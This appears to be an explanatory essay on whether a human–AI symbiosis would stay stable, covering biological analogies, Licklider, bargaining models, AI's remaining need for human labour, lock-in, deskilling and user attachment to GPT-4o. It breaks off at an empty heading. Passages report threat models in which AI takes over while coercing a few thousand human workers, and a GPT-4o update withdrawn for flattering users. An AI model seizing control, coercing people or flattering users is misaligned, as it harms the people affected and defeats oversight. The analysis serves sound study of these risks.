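# Would a symbiotic arrangement between humans and AI remain stable?

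## What is a symbiotic arrangement with AI, and what would make it stable?

A human–AI symbiosis is a close, lasting association between people and artificial intelligence. The word comes from biology, where the German botanist Anton de Bary used it in 1879 for different kinds of organisms living together, and computer researchers have applied it to people and machines since 1960. People who use it today usually hope that humans and advanced AI will go on needing each other, and that this need will keep the relationship good for humans even when AI is far more capable than they are. To judge that hope, we need to define "symbiosis", "benefit" and "stable" carefully, because each term covers several things, and one can be present without the others.

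### Benefit and need

A symbiosis can benefit both sides or only one. In a *mutualism*, each side is better off than it would be without the other. For example, a small wasp pollinates the fig tree, and the wasp's larvae live and feed inside the fig. In *commensalism*, one side gains and the other is hardly affected, as when a remora rides on a shark and feeds on its droppings. In *parasitism*, one side gains at the other's expense. Wolbachia bacteria pass to the next generation only through female insects, and they commonly harm their hosts, for instance by killing an infected mother's male embryos (Gerardo and Hurst, 2017, *Q&A*). People often use "symbiosis" to mean only mutualism, but the wider sense is more useful for AI because people and AI could live in a close and lasting association that is bad for one of them.

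Benefiting from a partnership is different from needing it. Legumes house nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots, but they do so only in some environments and can live without them. Cicadas and the bacteria that supply their nutrients die without each other. Biologists call the legume's kind of dependence facultative and the cicada's obligate, though many partnerships fall in between. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compiled experiments on 106 host-bacteria partnerships in which researchers removed the bacteria and measured the host's fitness, which is roughly its success at surviving and reproducing. Hosts lost 52% of their fitness when the bacteria were a kind that passes from parent to offspring, and 21% when they were a kind that each host picks up afresh. Some aphids lost no appreciable fitness. Dependence can also be one-sided, as when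 a parasite needs a host that would do better without it.

For AI, the matching measure is *independence*, the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without human cooperation. At an independence of 0.3, an AI would lose 70% of its output if people stopped working with it. *Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human were gone. An AI can be self-sufficient even if its independence is low. For example, an AI with an independence of 0.1 would lose 90% of its output in a break with humanity, but it would survive if it could still repair and rebuild its own machines.

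An organism's need for a partner doesn't show that it benefits from the partnership, as a laboratory accident illustrates. Bacteria infected a culture of amoebae and at first killed many of them and stunted the rest. Five years later the damage had gone, and neither organism could live without the other. In *Understanding Mutualism When There is Adaptation to the Partner*, de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005) see no evidence that the amoeba ever gained anything. It had lost the ability to live alone, which they call evolved dependence. Anyone who removed the bacteria at that point would have measured an enormous benefit from having them, even though an amoeba that had never been infected might have done just as well. They suspect that evolved dependence accounts for part of the measured benefit in most, if not all, known mutualisms.

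A society could likewise reorganise itself around AI until it cannot manage without the technology, even though it is no better off than before. This is called *lock-in*, a state that has become too hard to leave. Lock-in is mutual when neither side can leave, as with the amoeba and its bacteria.

### Licklider's partnership and its expected end

The idea that machines will be kind to people because they need them dates back to at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler put it forward in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a tongue-in-cheek letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that machines would one day rule the earth but would treat people roughly as people treat horses and dogs, because they would rely on humans to build, feed and mend them. He expected this to last only until machines could reproduce themselves. He also proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that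 if people could no longer do so, their servitude had already begun, a case of lock-in on the human side only.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, gave the first full account of symbiosis between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence that this would help was a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

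Licklider did not consider a system symbiotic if its designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left people to do whatever the machine could not. He called such systems, which were already common, "semi-automatic". The distinction is still useful because an AI can depend on people in this way, and that dependence shrinks as the AI improves.

Licklider did not expect the partnership he proposed between people and computers to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. But he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980, which left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use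 it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would keep that role.

The 1980 date was decades too early, but most of the later argument is still about his underlying picture, a partnership that ends when one partner no longer needs the other's contribution. He did not discuss what would become of people after the interim, or explain what the computer would get from the arrangement. The wasp gets food, but a computer in 1960 got nothing comparable, so his "symbiosis" was a metaphor for close teamwork. To apply the biological idea literally, we need some account of what makes an AI better or worse off. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, measures this by how far the AI achieves whatever goals its behaviour reliably serves, and makes no claim about whether it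 has feelings.

### Four scenarios

Current hopes are bolder than Licklider's, since they concern the time after machines have overtaken people. They come in four main forms.

In an arrangement based on **trade**, each side supplies something the other needs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people who remain indispensable to production keep their bargaining power in labour markets and in politics. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people might keep well-paid work even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. If this is right, the two sides would have an *exchange mutualism*, which would hold even if the AI did not care about people, because it would need what they supply.

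**Subordination.** AI becomes very capable but still does what people tell it to. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects this because humans set the goals of AI systems. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has set up a team to build superintelligence that is "subordinate" and "controllable", according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. Because this scenario relies on control, it can last even after AI no longer needs people. Much also depends on who controls the AI.

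**Care.** The AI looks after people because its goals include their interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that AI needs to care about people as a mother cares about her baby, and he expects an AI that doesn't to replace them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which remain unsure what those preferences are, because such a machine would have reason to accept correction. An AI's *alignment* is how much weight its goals give to human interests. A *care mutualism* is a mutualism that holds only because the AI's goals give weight to those interests.

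**Merger.** People and AI become so entangled, in bodies or in institutions, that they no longer form two sides that could part.

Real arrangements will be mixtures in which an AI might, for example, need people a little and care about them a little. We can classify such a case by asking whether both sides would still benefit if the AI didn't care. An arrangement based on trade fails once the AI no longer needs people, but a perfectly aligned AI could become fully independent without anyone suffering for it. This is why Mohseni treats the hope for lasting mutualism as a claim that trade, control or law can substitute for alignment, and argues that they cannot do so indefinitely.

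### Better off than what?

Whether an arrangement counts as mutualism depends on what it is compared with, and two comparisons are easy to confuse. The *pre-AI baseline* is how well off people were before AI. The *disagreement point* is what each side would have if cooperation broke down. People who bargain freely will insist on at least their disagreement point, but they could still end up below the pre-AI baseline.

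In an invented example, people had 100 units of income before AI, and people and AI working together now produce 500. Without human cooperation the AI could produce 400, so its independence is 0.8. People on their own would have only 60, because AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and materials. Both sides therefore gain from any deal that gives people more than 60 and the AI more than 400. In this example, they settle on 75 for people and 425 for the AI.

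| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | – |
| If cooperation breaks down | 60 | 400 |
| Under the agreement | 75 | 425 |

Nobody has threatened anybody, and people are better off accepting the deal than refusing it, but they are still a quarter poorer than they were before AI existed. Better negotiators could not have raised people above 100, because that would leave the AI with less than the 400 it can have without a deal.

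If the AI's independence falls to 0.5, it could produce only 250 alone. People could then ask for anything up to 250, and the AI would still do better by agreeing. This gives them *leverage*, the ability to make the other side worse off by withholding something it needs or imposing a cost on it. A good deal for people is now possible but not assured. How much they get between 60 and 250 depends on *bargaining power*, which is whatever lets one side take more of the gains from an agreement, such as patience, speed or the ability to commit. An AI with enough bargaining power could still hold people to 75.

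The result depends on the figure of 60. If people could always return to the life they had before, a breakdown would leave them with 100 and they would turn down anything less. Mohseni grants that an AI does not make people poorer by leaving if it can get what it wants without touching what they have. The figure could fall below 100 in at least three ways. People could lose a conflict or lose resources to a richer bidder, and Mohseni's model covers both. The third way, suggested by the amoeba, is that people could forget how to run hospitals and power grids without AI, and then they could not return to the baseline even if the AI left them entirely alone.

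The baseline can be criticized as a standard because it is a fixed level. It leaves out any growth people would have had without AI, and an arrangement that gave them 101 units out of a million would pass. Mohseni uses it to test the hope for mutualism, which is that people will be better off because of the relationship. He does not defend it as the right measure of fairness.

### Three meanings of "stable"

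In the most demanding sense, the arrangement is stable if it lasts as AI grows more capable. Mohseni defines a mutualism as persistent if both sides stay above their baselines at every point along a path of rising capability. A mutualism can fail this test without wrongdoing by either side. In the example with invented numbers, if the AI's independence gradually rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the best deal available to people falls from 250 to 100 and the mutualism ends.

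Stability can also mean recovery after a shock such as a war, a financial crash or a large cyberattack. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models coexistence in this sense, using equations with physical, psychological and social layers. It finds conditions under which coexistence returns to an equilibrium, and simulates shocks under different strengths of governance. Governed mutualism did well in the simulations, with almost no domination of one side by the other. Too little or too much governance could produce domination, stifled development, or a lock-in with weak benefits. These outcomes come from equations Chakraborty chose, not from data about actual societies, so they can't be used to determine how much governance is enough. The lock-in result is still a useful warning that an arrangement that is very hard to dislodge may not be worth having.

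Deep dependence seems to make a partnership harder to leave, but in some cases it also makes the partnership more vulnerable to shocks. A review titled *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* finds some evidence that species with little need of their partners go back to living alone more often. Aphids show the vulnerability. They depend on a bacterium, Buchnera, whose proteins become unstable in high heat, so a heatwave that the aphids might otherwise withstand can harm them by harming the bacterium. Gerardo and Hurst draw the general lesson that a dependent host is exposed to everything that harms its symbiont as well as everything that harms itself.

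The remaining sense concerns AI as a population. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and some variants will be more cooperative than others. Suppose an aligned variant leaves part of its resources to people, while a less aligned one keeps everything and so has more to grow with. A population of aligned AI systems is stable in the evolutionary sense if such less aligned variants cannot spread when they are rare. Preventing their spread takes *sanctions*, which are losses that someone imposes on a partner that takes without giving. Legumes impose them by cutting supplies to root nodules whose bacteria fix no nitrogen. For AI, Mohseni counts penalties from monitors, developers withdrawing a model, and customers leaving it as sanctions. His argument assumes that the variants that keep the most will spread the most. That is far from certain while people decide which models to copy,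 because a model that keeps everything for itself may find few buyers.

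## What does AI still need from people, and for how long?

AI systems in late 2026 still need people at every stage, from mining the quartz for their chips to choosing which research ideas to pursue. An exchange mutualism can last only while such needs remain. These needs are shrinking fastest in AI research and slowest in jobs that require physical work on site.

### Research and training

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to a Chinese report on the same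 data, 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), by mid-August agents in OpenAI's research division were running for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

OpenAI's November figures are a better measure of how much the agents can do alone than running time is. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

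The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the underlying benchmark figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

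Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would require making each researcher about ten times as productive. She works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and she allows for a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also use computing power. Her simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten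 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR reached a more modest conclusion from the amount of code alone. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

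A technology can multiply people's output tenfold and still produce almost nothing without them. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farm produces, but they would stand still if every farmer left. Cotra applies this test to AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and defines three milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it could make any progress at all without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the field up. In 2026 she judged that AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, because agents working alone would get badly stuck within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

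AI still needs people chiefly for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November study by METR, rated tasks by how long people take to do them. In METR's earlier results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. The study found some abilities still improving exponentially, mainly where software can check the answer. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

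Everyday work may also be harder for models than METR's tasks. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with measurements from inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that models were projected to complete 80% of the time were 33 times longer than in OpenAI's measurements and 41 times longer than in Google's. He had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both.

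METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In one extrapolation of Anthropic's data, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this projection as consistent with other methods. I expect the date to depend mainly on whether AI's judgment improves as fast as its coding did, which a trend line can't show.

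### Data, chips, power and legal standing

Language models first learned from text that people wrote, and developers still pay people to rate answers and write expert examples. Models can practise without a human marker when software can check their answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, and these are the fields where training by trial and error has driven the gains. A person usually still has to judge work whose success is vague or slow to appear, such as a new research direction. The need for human data is therefore narrowing to this kind of judgment, which is also what human researchers are still needed for. METR found no shortage of data holding Anthropic back.

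The physical links need far more labour. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, covers many of them. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, supposes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. The remaining workers, of whom Taiwan's chip industry has thousands, repair the machines and know quirks that no manual records. Mines, ordinary factories, and the power plants and grids that keep data centres running employ many more people. All of these need people for repairs, because machinery wears out and most of it still has to be fixed by a person.

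Nobody has counted how many people today's AI needs. Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee accepted that figure. That is roughly 1% of the world's workers, so AI could already do without most people's labour, though the 1% rely on others to feed, teach and treat them.

AI also needs people to act for it legally. No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so a company or a person has to own the data centre, hold the bank account and sign the contracts. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a machine could not be the inventor on a patent. This need takes hardly any labour to meet, since one director can sign for thousands of agents, and a legislature could remove it by passing one law.

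### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term people apply to very different systems. To reach it, AI systems would have to keep multiplying indefinitely after everyone had died, using robots to run the mines, factories and power plants. At first they would only have to keep the power on and maintain the buildings. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Eventually they would need new materials, energy sources and science.

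An AI with the skills for all this would still fail the test if people were running the power stations when they died. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI has the skills.

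Early in 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance it never happens. Yet he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so most of their disagreement is about the physical world.

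**Hands and repair.** Lee argues that robots can dance but still struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because their hands have far fewer touch sensors and coarser control than human hands. He worries even more about upkeep, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is uneconomic, while a human body can work for decades. He had visited a company whose simple sidewalk robots delivered lunches well, but six years later they still weren't everywhere. Cotra replies that manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor AI limits them more than poor hardware. If so, better AI would make the existing machines useful.

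Much depends on how fast robot production grows. Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. In ten years they would build about 10 million, which is at the low end of the number of people AI needs today. If output tripled every year, they would build nearly 300 million. Fewer robots would be needed if they worked day and night, and specialised machines could take many of the jobs, but a fleet that broke down every week would need much of its own labour for repairs. Replacing the people AI needs within ten years is possible this way but leaves little room for delay, and doing it within five would require a much faster buildup.

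**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies would already have trained models on the workers' know-how, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her reply has some force for chipmaking because models learn best from results that can be checked, and a chip either works or doesn't. Lee's workers also vanish suddenly, while a real handover would give AI years to learn alongside the staff.

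**Scattered tasks.** Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine jams, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many such jobs and people to do the rest. This is his best argument, because an AI population that can do only 99% of every job can't sustain itself. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together from very broad training. Robots would need similarly broad training for physical work, and she grants that the last step might take humanoid robots or something more exotic.

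**Profit.** Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that a chip factory with no staff would be hugely profitable. Lee doubted it, because saving a few thousand salaries would matter little unless the machines also ran faster. Cotra pointed to the shortage of factories, and Lee agreed that building more would be profitable. But a company that can automate 99% of a job and cheaply hire someone for the remainder has little reason to automate the rest. Commercial pressure could therefore shrink the human workforce enormously without making AI self-sufficient.

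Very capable AI might also design an alternative to robots, such as tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces much of the wider disagreement about AI risk to this possibility. Some people expect AI that has automated science to produce centuries' worth of new technology within months. Others think AI must first automate the physical industry behind that technology, which would take years and be visible while it happened. Many sceptics expect little acceleration. Lee's 50 years makes sense only if the fast view is wrong, and no experiment has yet settled whether it is.

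### Control without self-sufficiency

People could lose control of AI long before it can operate without them. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relies on unskilled workers who wear cameras on their heads and get instructions through earpieces. Lee thought such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people cost-effectively, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He believed it would take tens of millions of workers because the jobs are spread out. Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers.

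The number of people an AI needs matters because coercing or recruiting a few thousand people is much easier than winning the cooperation of tens of millions. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks. An AI needs to be self-sufficient only to outlive humanity. If it killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, it would destroy itself too, but it could survive by ruling people and putting them to work.

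### Human–machine teams

Chess is a small-scale precedent for Licklider's "fairly long interim". IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eight years later, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at managing the machines. People were therefore still adding value years after the best of them had lost to a computer, but they no longer do. Cotra notes that a human–AI team can now draw with a chess program if the human defers to the computer on every move, which makes the human "pure deadweight".

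Experiments in other fields suggest that human involvement makes results worse once the AI is clearly better. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. Human-AI teams did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved the result where people were better than the AI, but tended to worsen it where the AI was better. Teams lost most on decisions, where a person has to know when to overrule the AI, and did better at creating content.

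These experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, before AI agents could work for hours, and most used short tasks. Research in 2026 still looks like chess in 2005, because skilled people working with machines outperform machines alone. When agents fail a complex coding task three times out of four, a good engineer can still add a lot. But research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess, so the human role may last longer in research than it did in chess.

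### Would the economy still need human work?

People might still find paid work even if AI could do every job. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and model machines automating the simplest ones first. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if task complexity has a limit and machines reach it. Wages can start falling before that if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates a use for them.

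Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but more pessimistic about whether people will be needed. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "accessory" work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Comparative advantage helps explain why, since even a less productive worker can have something worth selling. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

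Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, each producing as much as one unit of computing power. With 9,000 units of computing power, people earn 10% of all income. With 999,000 units they earn 0.1%, even if each worker's pay hasn't changed. In Restrepo's long run, output is the sum of what people and computers contribute, so if everyone in this second economy stopped working, it would lose 0.1% of its output and its independence would be 0.999. A person could have a job and a decent wage there without being needed in any important sense.

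Technology has kept creating new work in the past, which is a reason for optimism. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) links about half of US employment growth since 1980 to occupations with new job titles. In its model, when automation makes labour cheaper, inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable and automating further becomes less so. This correction depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, at least at first. If machines become cheap enough relative to people, the model ends with every task automated. An AI that learns a new job as quickly as a person can would remove the early advantage that past workers had.

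Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offers a different reason in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): people are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines. Chess supports this. Millions of fans follow human players even though a program on any phone could beat them, and the best players earn a living from the game. The same preference could sustain work for nurses, teachers, priests and musicians even when machines are technically better. But the customers for this work are other people, who need incomes themselves. An AI that did not share the preference would not need human musicians any more than before.

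## How far do people depend on AI, and could they stop?

People increasingly depend on AI, and it depends less and less on them, but most people could still give it up. If every chatbot stopped working tomorrow, a school or a small shop would have an awkward few weeks, while software companies would find it much harder. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of developers who use AI tools or plan to at 84%. Anthropic says its model Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its engineers could go back to writing code by hand, but they would produce far less, and rivals who kept using AI would overtake them.

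### How useful help becomes hard to give up

People can come to depend on AI through a series of decisions that each make sense at the time but make it harder to stop. For example, a hospital might buy an AI tool for reading scans. At first its radiologists still read every scan, so the hospital could easily switch the tool off. The tool works well, so the radiologists start to look closely only at the scans it flags, and they get less practice. When two of them retire, the hospital saves money by not replacing them, and it stops paying for the software it used before. Switching the tool off would now mean hiring radiologists, who take a decade or more to train. Other hospitals have also bought the tool and have shorter waiting lists because of it, so a hospital that stopped using it would lose patients to them.

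In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a whole market can get stuck like this. He modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, an effect economists call increasing returns.

In a version with invented numbers, firms choose one after another, in random order, whether to have people or AI do their accounts. Half would do 10 units better with people, and half with AI. Each firm that picks a method also makes it 1 unit more valuable to later adopters, because more training, software and advice become available for it. While the two methods have similar numbers of users, every firm chooses the one it prefers. But if a chance run of AI-preferring firms puts AI more than 10 firms ahead, the firms that prefer people start choosing AI too, so every later firm adds to AI's lead.

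| AI's lead, in firms | What a firm that prefers people would lose by choosing them |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing (it gains 5) |
| 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 50 |
| 110 | 100 |

When the lead is 20, a government could keep human accountants in business with a grant of just over 10 units to each firm that prefers them, but when the lead is 110, the grant would have to exceed 100. Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a locked-in market for this reason. The winning method also need not be the best one. Arthur's earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), found that the overall result can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational, because each firm weighs its own gain and ignores how its choice affects later firms.

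The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that serious cases of lock-in to an inferior technology are rare, because if a better one exists and switching is worth the cost, somebody can make money by organising the switch. This argument is strong when a company wants to replace one AI supplier with another. It is weaker when the company wants to go back to human work, because nobody owns a profession's skills, so nobody can collect the profit from rebuilding them. A hospital that pays to train a radiologist, for example, may lose her to a competitor. A company can therefore be able to change AI suppliers but unable to stop using AI.

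### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

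On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. That was about three points higher than on days without AI in the same later months, but no higher than before the doctors had ever used AI. Comparing only the later months would therefore overstate AI's benefit. If the drop in unaided detection is real, the doctors resemble the amoeba that came to need its bacteria without ever gaining from them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients were also younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that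 neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years of experience to forget how to do their job. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This effect might wear off after a few weeks without the tool, but the researchers did not follow the doctors to find out.

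Experiments with learners are easier to interpret because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. People who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. The developers took only one test after one task, so we don't know whether the AI group would have caught up on the job. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of programming students and found no significant effect on exam results, although three of the studies let students use AI in the exam itself.

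*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem in school mathematics. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, those with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without the tutor.

That result does not hold for every way of using AI. In November 2026, a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of 1,686 papers. Students tended to learn more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one of the trials, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. In another, 22 programmers worked with either an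 AI assistant or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Performance fell further among those who had worked with the AI.

Most of the newer studies in the review took place in universities, and few followed students for longer than a week or so, so they can't show how twelve years of school with AI affect someone. A larger trial gives some reason for concern even about AI meant for teaching. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses an experiment with 2,379 undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities, so the tutor may have displaced other kinds of study. Final grades reflect effort and coursework as well as skill, and the experiment can't separate them.

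People may not notice what they are failing to learn. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants' scores with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards. Once alone, those who had asked for AI gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker participants may have asked for help more often. Motivation can suffer too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI for twelve problems and then lost it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems, and skipped more, than people who had never had AI. More people seem to have dropped out of the group that never had AI, which could have exaggerated the gap.

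Lock-in depends more on whether learners acquire a skill than on whether practising doctors keep it. A profession can lose a skill even if no member forgets it, when newcomers never learn it and older members retire. No experiment has run long enough to show AI causing this, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. If it does happen, it will lower people's disagreement point, which is how well off they would be if the arrangement ended.

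### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also find an AI hard to give up because they are fond of it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing a model people relied on had been a mistake.

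In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the attachment, since free users could not choose GPT-4o. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The protesters were a small minority of ChatGPT's users, but their earlier protests had kept the model available for about six more months. During that time several families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions or suicide.

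A chatbot doesn't need a plan to survive in order to gain defenders as GPT-4o did, because developers train chatbots partly on what users like. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. The company eventually retired the model, but it had a newer one to offer in exchange. A company or regulator without a replacement would find it harder to retire a popular model.

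### Should people hand over decisions?

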